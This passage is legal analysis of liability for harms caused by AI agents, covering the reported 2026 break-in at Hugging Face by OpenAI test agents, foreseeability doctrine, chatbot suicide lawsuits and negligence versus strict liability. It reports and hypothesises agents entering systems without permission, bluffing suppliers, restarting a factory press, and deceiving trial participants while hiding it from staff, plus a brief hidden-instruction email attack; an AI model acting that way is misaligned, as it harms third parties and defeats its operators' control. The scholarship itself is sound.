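Under Hallevy's model of direct liability, a machine can itself be guilty, so there is no need to find a guilty human. The model treats a machine as having knowledge if it takes in facts and processes them, and as having intent if it pursues an aim. Few crimes require feelings such as hatred, so Hallevy sees no general bar to convicting a machine. Human punishments would be adapted, with deletion of the software corresponding to the death penalty and switching it off for a fixed period corresponding to imprisonment.

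Coco reports that most scholars reject criminal responsibility for AI, and agrees with them. Punishment presupposes someone who can suffer its consequences or feel guilt, and AI, as people usually understand it, can do neither. Companies are a partial counterexample, since the law can punish them even though they can't feel guilt either. But a fine on a company costs its owners money and gives its managers a reason to change how they work. Deleting a model has a similar effect only if the loss hurts its developer, and then the punishment is in effect a fine on the developer, who may have done nothing wrong.

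Deterrence fails for the more practical reason that the developer can, without a trial, retrain an agent to make it less likely to hack, so a conviction adds nothing. It is also unclear what the court would punish, because an agent is usually one temporary copy of a model that many customers share. Deleting the copies that broke into Hugging Face would achieve nothing once the test was over, and deleting the model would punish everyone who relied on it.

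Abbott and Sarch, legal scholars whom Coco cites, use the term "hard AI crimes" for crimes that nobody can trace to a person's wrongful act. These crimes are the best case for punishing machines. The victim is owed money and a safer system, but civil courts and regulators can order both without finding the software guilty.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

As of 13 October 2026, no prosecutor had filed criminal charges over the break-in at Hugging Face or a later one at an Australian government health website, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). California's Attorney General had opened an inquiry. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as it stands.

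Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, disagrees. He thinks only the first company to which this happened could say it didn't know its agents might hack, and that after several incidents another one would be "at a minimum knowing". His argument makes a good case for recklessness, but knowledge is harder to establish. As with Coco's general, a company can know that its agents are able to hack without knowing that a particular test will lead them to break into a particular firm's servers. The answer could change if someone at the company noticed a break-in under way and let it continue. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, made an allegation of that kind in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that he called both the test and the company's reported failure to limit the damage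 on discovering it "reckless". The letter was part of a congressional investigation, which can't bring charges.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 29 September 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face incident violated California's computer-access law. It seeks no damages, only a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

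The next day, Hawley chaired the Senate hearing at which Ohm testified. Hawley argued that the makers of a recklessly built product should be held responsible for the damage it causes. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the other Republicans on the panel were more concerned with staying ahead of China. Ohm saw a place for criminal law but warned that the need to prove intent could limit its use, and suggested negligence claims and consumer protection law as alternatives.

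On 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose criminal and civil penalties for hacking by AI agents. They planned to introduce the bill, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Hawley had already sponsored the GUARD Act, which links a company's crime to what its software does. It would punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them towards self-harm or violence. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously in April, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

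Reports of the hacking bill differ on how much fault it requires. The day after the hearing, Roll Call wrote that AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. A Taiwanese news summary (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*) describes a lower standard for developers, who would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. The phrase "should have known" describes negligence. Unless the bill also requires a gross deviation from proper care, a developer could commit a crime through carelessness that normally leads only to a civil suit. Murphy has said that executives could go to jail.

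Suppose the purchasing agent's developer never tested what the agent would do with a password in an old email, and didn't know the agent might use it to log in. If the bill requires recklessness, the developer is innocent, because it wasn't aware of the risk. If "should have known" is enough, a jury could convict the developer on the ground that a reasonable developer would have run the test. The false quote would not be a crime under either version, because the bill covers only hacking.

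## When is unexpected AI behaviour foreseeable?

A reasonable developer tests for hacking only if it can foresee that its agent might hack. The purchasing agent's developer will say that nobody could have foreseen it. Customers pay for an agent that gets low prices by methods nobody specified, and a developer who could list all those methods in advance would have little need for a model. If the agent uses a supplier's password that it found in an old email thread, the developer may be right that nobody predicted it.

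That answer succeeds in a negligence case only if someone had to predict the event in that much detail. Abungu (2026) expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to describe it in specific ones. Courts have been choosing between such descriptions since long before AI.

### The exact event and the kind of harm

In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil spread to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the operator was not liable for the fire. The operator could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but fire was a different kind of damage.

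In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and the resulting explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because it was foreseeable that a child might get burned playing with a paraffin lamp, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

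These decisions are consistent if fouling and fire are different kinds of damage, while burns from a flame and burns from an explosion are the same kind. That seems sensible, but a lawyer who described the Sydney loss as "damage to a wharf from spilled oil" could have made the fire count as foreseeable too. A lawyer can also describe the purchasing agent's login broadly or narrowly.

| Description of the login | Could a reasonable developer foresee it? |
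|---|---|
| The agent found this supplier's password in this email thread and read its lowest price | Almost certainly not |
| An agent that could read old emails used a password it found there | Probably, since people do send passwords by email |
| An agent entered another company's system without permission to get a better deal | Probably, if the agent can use the web and other people's passwords |
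| An agent did something harmful while pursuing its goal | Yes, but that is true of every agent |

The false quote is easier to foresee under almost any description, because human buyers bluff and the model behind the agent learned from human-written text.

A court can narrow the choice by asking what made the developer careless. If the developer should have stopped the agent from using any password it came across, the danger was unauthorised entry, and this login is an example. The particular email thread then matters as little as the explosion did in *Hughes*. If the developer's only mistake was failing to stop the agent from placing the same order twice, the login is more like the fire in Sydney. This approach works less well when the claimant complains that the developer tested too little, because testing is meant to reveal every sort of fault. The claimant should then have to identify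 a test that a reasonable developer would have run and that would have revealed this fault.

### The argument that AI breaks the test

Rachum-Twaig argues in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020) that AI-based robots, which here include programs without bodies, are unforeseeable by design. Designers can add fixed rules that override a system's choices, but adding enough rules to make all its conduct foreseeable would defeat the purpose of machine learning.

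Rachum-Twaig accepts that the type of harm is often foreseeable even when the system's behaviour is not. If a self-driving car runs a red light for unexplained reasons, a collision is a predictable result. The worry is about more capable systems that could cause almost any type of harm. A personal assistant might pass its user's medical details to a stranger, perhaps because it predicted that this would help. A home security robot might misidentify a family member as a burglar and lock them in. Victims get nothing if courts call such harms unforeseeable, but if courts call everything an AI system does foreseeable, defendants pay for harms they could not have avoided and foreseeability no longer limits liability.

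Rachum-Twaig's examples are weaker than the argument. Anyone who designs a security robot that controls the locks should consider that it might lock the wrong person in. The harm a system can do depends heavily on what its designers and users connect it to, and they know what they have connected. The worry is more realistic for a general-purpose agent with access to email, payments and the web, because that combination allows many more kinds of harm than anyone is likely to list.

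Bathaee argued that opaque models defeat the law's tests of intent, and sees a similar problem with causation. In Bathaee's example, a designer gives a trading program access to market data and a Twitter account, and instructs it to maximise profit. The program learns to place and withdraw orders rapidly and to retweet news articles, some of them false, before and after it trades. The price of a security then collapses within seconds, and the program makes money. The designer did not foresee the retweets and can't work out afterwards what part they played in the strategy.

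The designer's ignorance before the crash is a poor defence to negligence, because a program that is rewarded only for profit and can broadcast to the public has an obvious way to move prices with false news. Bathaee also thinks that a designer who failed to prohibit such conduct was probably negligent, but did not intend it. In this example, the model's opacity is less of an obstacle to showing foreseeability than to proving what happened. The investors have to prove that the retweets or the withdrawn orders contributed to their losses, and the designer's ignorance after the crash makes this harder.

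### Unpredictability as a known risk

Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that developers should not escape liability for personal injury just because the path to the injury was new, complex or obscure. This is close to the reasoning in *Hughes*. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that words such as "autonomous" and "unpredictable" can mislead lawyers about whether existing law is adequate, because AI causes harm through particular applications, which people choose. Kim thinks the main difficulty is that so many people's conduct lies between the technology and the harm.

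A developer can also plan for surprises without knowing what they will be. Suppose the purchasing agent does something nobody had thought of in 20 of 10,000 trial negotiations, a rate of 0.2%. If customers then run 50,000 similar negotiations a month, the developer should expect about 100 surprises a month. It can limit the damage they do by restricting the agent, for example by preventing it from logging in with stored passwords.

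*The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) suggests questions for courts that follow the same logic, including whether unpredictable behaviour could cause serious harm in the use in question and whether a human can override an unreasonable decision. A developer can answer both questions before release without predicting individual decisions.

Describing the risk broadly could make every harm foreseeable, and Rachum-Twaig is right that it weakens foreseeability as a limit on liability. But foreseeability alone does not establish negligence, since the claimant must still show that the defendant failed to take a precaution worth taking. Judge Cason drew the same distinction in the Georgia case against OpenAI. If courts describe the risk broadly, they will need to be more exacting about precautions.

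Rachum-Twaig would specify some of those precautions in advance. Designers and operators would have to monitor their systems, build in an emergency brake, and keep supporting and repairing them. A defendant who failed to do so would be presumed negligent. Otherwise, the claimant would have to prove negligence in the usual way. These duties give developers clearer guidance than a general requirement to be reasonable, but an emergency brake is little use against an agent that can log in and read a price list before anyone notices.

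*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* (2026) would instead make liability depend on why the system failed, and would have developers record the provenance of their workflows. That would help the investors in Bathaee's example if the records could show why the program retweeted what it did.

### Users who cannot see the error

Many AI tools only advise a human, who makes the decision. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, considers such tools in medicine, finance, data security and partly automated driving, and concludes that negligence law will probably often fail to compensate people injured by the tools' errors.

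Suppose a radiologist reads 94 scans in 100 correctly and an AI tool reads 97 correctly. The tool misses a tumour on one scan, and the radiologist follows its advice. The tool may be more accurate because it detects patterns that the radiologist can't see, in which case looking at the scan again won't reveal the mistake. Overruling the tool whenever they disagree would lose much of its benefit. The radiologist may know that about 3 readings in 100 will be wrong and still have no way of telling which. A court could easily find that following the tool was reasonable, and the patient would then have no claim against the radiologist.

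Selbst also points to the security flaws AI brings to decisions that software didn't previously affect, and to bias. A tool may make more mistakes with one group of patients than with another. A developer can discover this from thousands of scans, but a doctor can't discover it from a single scan.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce used a radiologist as an example in its July 2026 statement on English law. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect, and harmful. An error that is hard to detect therefore excuses the radiologist but helps the patient's case against the developer. An English patient may also be able to sue the hospital, which can't pass its duty to protect patients on to a supplier. The hospital could be liable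 for a faulty tool even if it had taken every reasonable step, and could then seek a contribution from the developer.

The manager in the hinge case has a weaker excuse than the radiologist. Anyone at the furniture maker who read the agent's emails could have checked whether a competitor had really offered the hinges for 15% less.

### When an AI system's act might relieve the people behind it

A careless defendant can avoid liability if a later event breaks the chain of causation, so that the law treats that event, rather than the defendant's carelessness, as the cause of the harm. For example, a criminal's decision to stab someone usually breaks the chain between the knife's maker and the injury. A developer might argue that its AI agent's decision to log in should have the same effect.

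HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* reports that the Taskforce's January 2026 draft compared an AI system's autonomous behaviour with an "act of God", a natural event so extreme that it displaces the defendant's wrong as the cause of the harm. The Taskforce thought a system that learned new principles of behaviour might conceivably break the chain of causation, but it expected courts to be slow to find that it had, partly because there are policy reasons to find a legal person liable.

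Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the final statement's firmer position that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on the system's capabilities, its level of autonomy, and how closely people supervised it or should have.

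Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains why the Taskforce treats an autonomous act differently from a criminal's misuse. An AI system's act resembles a human decision, but there may be no one else the law could hold responsible. That is a policy reason and has little to do with causation. A better reason is that the developer built the agent to make decisions without asking anyone. If the risk of a bad decision is part of what made the developer's conduct careless, that decision can hardly excuse the developer.

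The phrase "acts of the kind" favours claimants because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the exact act. But it may be narrower than the rule in *Hughes*, which concerns the kind of *harm*. A developer might foresee that its agent would cost suppliers money by deceiving them, but not that it would enter their computers. If courts applied the Taskforce's wording literally, the developer might have a defence for the login that it would not have under *Hughes*.

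The agent's conduct is most likely to relieve the developer of liability when someone else has changed the risk. Suppose the furniture maker ignored clear instructions and gave the agent ten years of archived email. If the developer had no reason to expect that, the furniture maker looks responsible rather than the developer. The Taskforce similarly thinks that the developer of a general-purpose foundation model that other companies adapt for their own products is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A company that builds a narrow application on the model is more exposed to liability.

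Suppose a fraudster sent the furniture maker an email containing hidden instructions for the agent to break into the supplier's system. Under the Taskforce's view, the developer would probably not be liable for the fraudster's misuse unless the agent was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with knives because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. The comparison also seems weak for agents that routinely read strangers' emails, because a developer who knows that strangers can plant instructions in those emails has a specific danger to guard against.

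The hinge supplier's loss is still purely financial, so under English law the supplier would usually also have to show that the defendant had assumed responsibility to it. A buyer bargaining for a discount rarely assumes such responsibility. The Taskforce's analysis would be more useful if the agent had logged in to a factory's controls and injured someone.

### Proving that a precaution would have worked

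The victim must also prove factual causation, and the Taskforce suggests that experts could help by running simulations with different inputs or safeguards. Suppose the developer should have hidden stored passwords from the agent. An expert reruns the negotiation 1,000 times without that safeguard and the agent logs in 300 times. With the safeguard, which misses a few passwords, it logs in 20 times. If the safeguard never causes a login itself, the chance that it would have prevented this one is

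(300 − 20) / 300 ≈ 93%

That is well above the 50% an English civil court requires. If a cruder safeguard had reduced the logins only to 200, the chance would be about 33%, and the claim would ordinarily fail even though the safeguard was worth having.

Sometimes no such experiment is possible, perhaps because the developer has deleted the logs or retired the model. A&O Shearman reports that courts could then draw inferences against a defendant whose poor records created the uncertainty. English courts have also relaxed the rules on causation when scientists could not determine what caused the harm. In *Fairchild*, workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, but nobody could identify which exposure had caused it. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that it was enough that a defendant's breach had materially increased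 the risk. Another rule covers several careless parties who each contribute to a single harm, even if none of their contributions was necessary for it.

The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not extend these rules to AI. But they are exceptions, and courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that certainty about proof of causation might have to wait for decided cases. He also acknowledged a gap when a perfectly reasonable deployment causes harm. The victim bears that loss unless a contract or strict liability covers it.

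### Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge who chairs the Taskforce, gave a more specific warning in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* in August 2026. He said that app developers may well be liable if they market chatbot friends to teenagers without taking enough care over how the bots respond to subjects such as self-harm (Vos, 2026).

A judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had already allowed a claim of that kind to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. He had spent months talking to chatbots that play fictional characters on the app Character.AI. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked.

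Her complaint alleged that people at Google had recognised the danger before the app existed. The founders had wanted to release LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model, in 2021, but Google had refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". The complaint also alleged that Character.AI did not verify users' ages and that many of its chatbots insisted they were real people.

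The companies replied that they had no duty to prevent the death. In Florida, a duty to prevent suicide ordinarily requires custody or control of the person, as a hospital has over a patient, and Garcia conceded that the companies had no physical custody of her son. The judge instead applied a broader rule, under which a defendant has a duty if its conduct creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and it can control that risk. On 21 May 2025 she held that Garcia's many allegations about the defendants' knowledge of the app's risks were enough to support such a duty, and she allowed the negligence claim to continue. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

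At that stage a judge must assume that the claimant's facts are true, so the order did not establish what anyone at the companies knew or whether the chatbot caused the death. It also described the risk very generally, which is appropriate when deciding whether any duty exists. A jury deciding whether this death was within the scope of liability would have needed a narrower description. The 2021 warning was about people reading too much into a chatbot's words. Suicide is a very different harm, though the connection is closer when the user is 14 and the chatbot insists it is real. No jury decided the point, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give claimants false hope.

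ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes Garcia's suit as one of several. In August 2025, a California couple, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, who had confided in ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. If so, OpenAI had much more specific notice than the 2021 warning gave Google, because the alerts concerned this user. OpenAI could reply that no employee saw the alerts, which might matter if the Raines had to prove what someone knew. But it would be a weak defence to negligence, because a reasonable company checks its own alerts.

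### Whether earlier warnings make later harm foreseeable

A developer sued today over a teenager's death can hardly claim that nobody had thought of the danger, because newspapers widely covered the suit Garcia filed in October 2024. That suit is good evidence that developers received a warning, but because it settled, it does little to show that the warning was correct. A complaint should lead a reasonable developer to investigate, and the developer's further duties should depend on what it finds.

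A warning is more useful to a claimant if it concerned a similar system and a similar kind of harm, and came early enough for the defendant to act. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" is less useful.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of foreseeability. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* connects it with the Taskforce's statement, published the same month. If the purchasing agent had used the supplier's password in March 2026, its developer could have argued that the risk of agents breaking into other companies' systems was still largely theoretical. By November that argument was much harder to make. The developer could still point out that OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test, while its own agent was buying hinges. But in both cases an agent entered another company's system to reach its goal without being told to,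 and that similarity probably matters more than the difference in tasks.

A company that builds AI agents should follow reports of how other agents fail, but a furniture maker that uses one can reasonably leave most of that to its supplier, at least until an incident is in the general news. A developer's own test results would be stronger notice of a risk than either those reports or news coverage.

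The Taskforce suggests that a developer who issues updates to address risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. Developers might therefore conclude that it is safer not to respond to warnings. A&O Shearman acknowledges this perverse incentive but expects other concerns to outweigh it, because failing to issue an update could itself be careless and makes an injury more likely.

Publicity about incidents can also reduce the victim's damages, because English courts can reduce an award for contributory negligence, meaning the claimant's own carelessness. By November 2026 the hinge supplier also had reason to know that an AI agent might use any password it could find. If the supplier had emailed that password to a customer years earlier and never changed it, a court could find the furniture maker liable in negligence but still leave the supplier with part of the loss.

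## Should those behind an AI system be liable only for carelessness?

Suppose instead that the purchasing agent does more than read a price list. While looking for the supplier's production costs, it logs in to the factory's control system and restarts a metal press, which crushes a delivery driver's hand. The developer had run every test that a reasonable developer would run, and the furniture maker had followed the developer's instructions. The driver cannot recover damages from either of them in negligence, because neither was careless.

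Many scholars think that the furniture maker or the AI agent's developer should pay even if neither was careless. A court could treat the agent as the furniture maker's employee or as the developer's defective product. It could also make whoever released the agent pay for any harm it causes, however careful they were.

| Rule | What the driver must prove | What companies gain by doing |
|---|---|---|
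| Negligence | Someone left out a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury | Taking the precautions a court would expect, and keeping proof |
| Vicarious liability | The agent itself did wrong while doing its employer's work | Choosing a well-behaved agent and supervising it |
| Design defect | The design caused the injury and was too dangerous, usually because a safer one was available | Improving the design, but not always the procedures around it |
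| Strict liability | The agent caused the injury | Taking any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, or releasing less |

### The defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with reservations, as the main rule for general-purpose foundation models. Most scholars of AI liability have preferred a stricter rule, but many were writing about narrower systems such as self-driving cars. A foundation model has so many uses that its developer can't list all the ways people might misuse it.

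In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and empty it. If developers had to pay for all the harm their models made possible, this developer would have to pay for the theft, even though it only offered a good programming course. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would accept that result.

The main argument for limiting liability to carelessness is that AI systems produce benefits their developers don't get paid for. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask benefit from the answer, but a few use it to harm themselves. If the developer has to pay for every such injury but collects only a small part of the benefit, it will make the model refuse too often. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if giving the answer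 was unjustified.

Supporters of strict liability reply that governments can subsidise useful AI. Ramakrishnan argues that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's decision about medicine doses. Only a subsidy for answers about doses would, and no legislature is likely to enact one.

This argument is strong for models that give information but weaker for agents that act. The furniture maker pays for its purchasing agent and keeps the savings, so most of the benefit goes to people who already pay for it, and none goes to the driver. Making the developer and its customer pay for crushed hands would raise the agent's price, but it's hard to see what public benefit would be lost.

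Ramakrishnan also wants courts to change negligence law in two ways. Developers would owe a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. That would help the hinge supplier, whose loss is purely financial. *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) provides some precedent. In that case, New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who had defrauded outsiders. A dissenting judge objected that this was an ordinary case of pure economic loss. The majority stressed that the bank knew, or should have known, that this employee might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan thinks the case against a developer is stronger, because the developer made the agent rather than hiring it.

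The other change would let a victim take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model clearly malfunctions, for example by urging a user to commit suicide. Courts already do something similar under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which applies to accidents of a kind that ordinarily happen because someone was careless. Ramakrishnan points out that victims may struggle to find expert witnesses, because so many people who understand these models have worked for the developers or depend on them for access.

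But a malfunction is weaker evidence of carelessness when a system is used more. If a chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day and goes badly wrong in one out of every 50 million, it will do so twice a day. Each failure shows that the failure rate isn't zero, but not that a reasonable developer would have achieved a lower rate. A jury that finds for the victim every time would in effect be applying strict liability. Ramakrishnan accepts that the doctrine moves negligence toward strict liability, but the developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

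### Treating the agent as an employee

If vicarious liability extended to AI agents, the furniture maker would have to compensate the hinge supplier for the false quote, even if it had chosen and supervised the agent carefully. Ramakrishnan calls this an advantage over negligence.

Employers aren't liable for everything their employees do. If a careful van driver hits a child who runs out from between parked cars, the driver has done nothing wrong and the employer owes nothing. Before a court can hold anyone vicariously liable for an AI agent, it must decide what counts as a wrong by a machine that owes no legal duties.

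This is manageable for fraud, because a court can take the ordinary definition and ask whether the agent's conduct fits it. Ramakrishnan thinks an agent that pursues ends can have intentions in the sense that matters here. Carelessness is harder because when a model produces a wrong diagnosis, there may be no reasoning for a judge to criticise. The court then needs a benchmark for the system's performance, and people disagree about what it should be.

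Even with a benchmark, a developer could reduce its liability by withholding users' earlier conversations from its chatbots, which would make those users less safe. In an example of Ramakrishnan's, a user's messages to one chatbot show that the user is probably suicidal. A week later the user asks another chatbot from the same developer about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. The second chatbot had no access to the earlier conversation, so a person in its position would have done nothing careless, and the developer owes nothing for the chatbot's conduct. If the same chatbot had handled both conversations, the developer might be liable.

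The analogy also fails when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. The model then works for whoever downloaded it, so the developer no longer resembles its employer, even if the developer published it without safeguards.

Vicarious liability is therefore more convincing against deployers than developers, and more convincing for wrongs that look deliberate than for mistakes. The furniture maker sent the agent to bargain on its behalf and kept the discount. In the case of the driver's injured hand, a court would first have to decide whether restarting the press was careless by the standards of purchasing agents, and nobody has written those standards.

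### Whether design-defect law escapes fault

The most common test for a dangerous design looks a lot like negligence, even though lawyers often call product liability strict. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, a claimant must prove that the product's design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant then loses unless it proves that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how likely and how serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design would have cost.

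These are the terms of Judge Hand's formula, and a developer with a reasonable design wins. The important difference is that the developer has the burden of proving its design was reasonable, instead of the driver having to prove what was wrong with it. That matters a great deal when only the developer understands the system. The law is stricter for resellers, who can be liable for a defect they didn't create and couldn't have found.

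Some states also ask whether a product was less safe than consumers expect, whatever alternative designs were available. Ramakrishnan regards this as arguably the only strict test of a design, but it protects customers better than bystanders. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a company whose fertiliser someone had turned into a bomb, because the victims couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The hinge supplier would have a similar problem, because a furniture maker that buys an aggressive bargaining agent may get exactly what it expects.

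The focus on design can also leave out what the developer did wrong. Engineers don't design a model's behaviour directly, as they design a chainsaw. Training produces the behaviour, and testing is supposed to reveal it. If the complaint is that the developer tested too little, or that its staff ignored warnings about a user, asking jurors about an alternative design is confusing. Product liability also requires a sale or some other distribution. OpenAI was running its own test of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and no customer had bought them.

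Whether software counts as a product is unsettled in American law. In *Garcia*, the case about a teenager's suicide, the judge held that the Character.AI chatbot was a product.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, suggests that treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect would make the law stricter, because manufacturers are liable for such defects however careful they were. But a manufacturing defect is normally a flaw in one item, like a cracked bottle, whereas every copy of a badly trained model has the same flaw. A court would also need to decide how much data is adequate, probably by asking what a reasonable developer would have used.

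### The case for strict liability

The law already imposes strict liability for a few activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Weil would extend strict liability to developing the most advanced AI.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) starts from the economic idea that whoever creates a risk should bear its cost. Developers who bear that cost have a reason to look for the cheapest way to reduce the risk. This approach also saves courts from having to work out what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

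Weil's best argument is that making developers pay for every injury their AI systems cause gives them a reason to invent better precautions. A developer that only has to take reasonable care can stop once it has adopted the well-established precautions. Those may not be good enough, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe.

Weil also argues that negligence law is mostly about how carefully people carry out an activity and seldom about whether they should do it at all. A truck driver who takes a long scenic route exposes more pedestrians to danger, but few judges would call the choice of route negligent. Similarly, Weil thinks that if a model does harm that no known precaution could have prevented, no one would be liable under negligence law. Ramakrishnan answers that the release itself can be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court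 held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This is a good answer when the release was unreasonable, but the two rules still give different results when the release was reasonable and someone was hurt anyway, as the delivery driver was.

Strict liability would also simplify proof of causation. If a developer carelessly skipped a test, a driver suing for negligence must show that the test would have prevented the injury. Under strict liability, the driver need only show that the agent restarted the press. Ramakrishnan replies that American courts often relax the negligence requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act was wrongful because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may infer that the act caused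 it.

Under existing law, strict liability covers an "abnormally dangerous activity", which must be uncommon and create a highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care. Weil argues that training the most advanced models is clearly uncommon because it takes enormous computing resources, but expects a dispute about the size of the risk. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread, which would make the activity more common. Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. Strict liability for developers would therefore probably have to come from a legislature.

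### Harms too large to pay for

No company can pay more than it has, and this weakens every rule that relies on damages. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The chance of this is 2% without a safety programme, and the developer can choose among three programmes.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected loss if always liable |
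|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is easily the best for the public. It costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents $800 million more in expected harm. But under strict liability the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so its cheapest option is the basic programme, which costs it $60 million in total, including its expected loss.

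Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because a developer can escape liability by being careful. This is partly right: negligence improves the incentive, but doesn't make it strong enough to get the best result. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than $60 million. If the court insists on the comprehensive programme, however, a developer that cares only about money will stay with the basic one and risk liability, because $60 million is still less than $200 million.

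Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. Weil proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces others into joining and hides this from the staff. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

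*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives the general formula:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

S is one victim's punitive damages, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for. C_P is the victim's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total expected harm from the system, counting only harms small enough to pay for. E_P measures how much precautions against this kind of injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injuries also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they reduce it by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure across all harms small enough to pay for. In the clinical trial, E_P and E_A are equal, so each victim gets $2 billion × ($100,000 / $10 million) = $20 million.

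The example works out neatly because it treats the smaller disaster as certain. Suppose the chance that the trial would go wrong was only one in ten. A developer that then paid $2 billion would be paying, on average, $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The formula can correct this, because the expected payable harm falls to $1 million and each award rises to $200 million. But the hundred awards then come to $20 billion, which would bankrupt most companies. Weil concedes that the scheme works badly if such warnings are unlikely. (Weil also suggests estimating C_T from the harm that the system actually did, which would lose the correction.)

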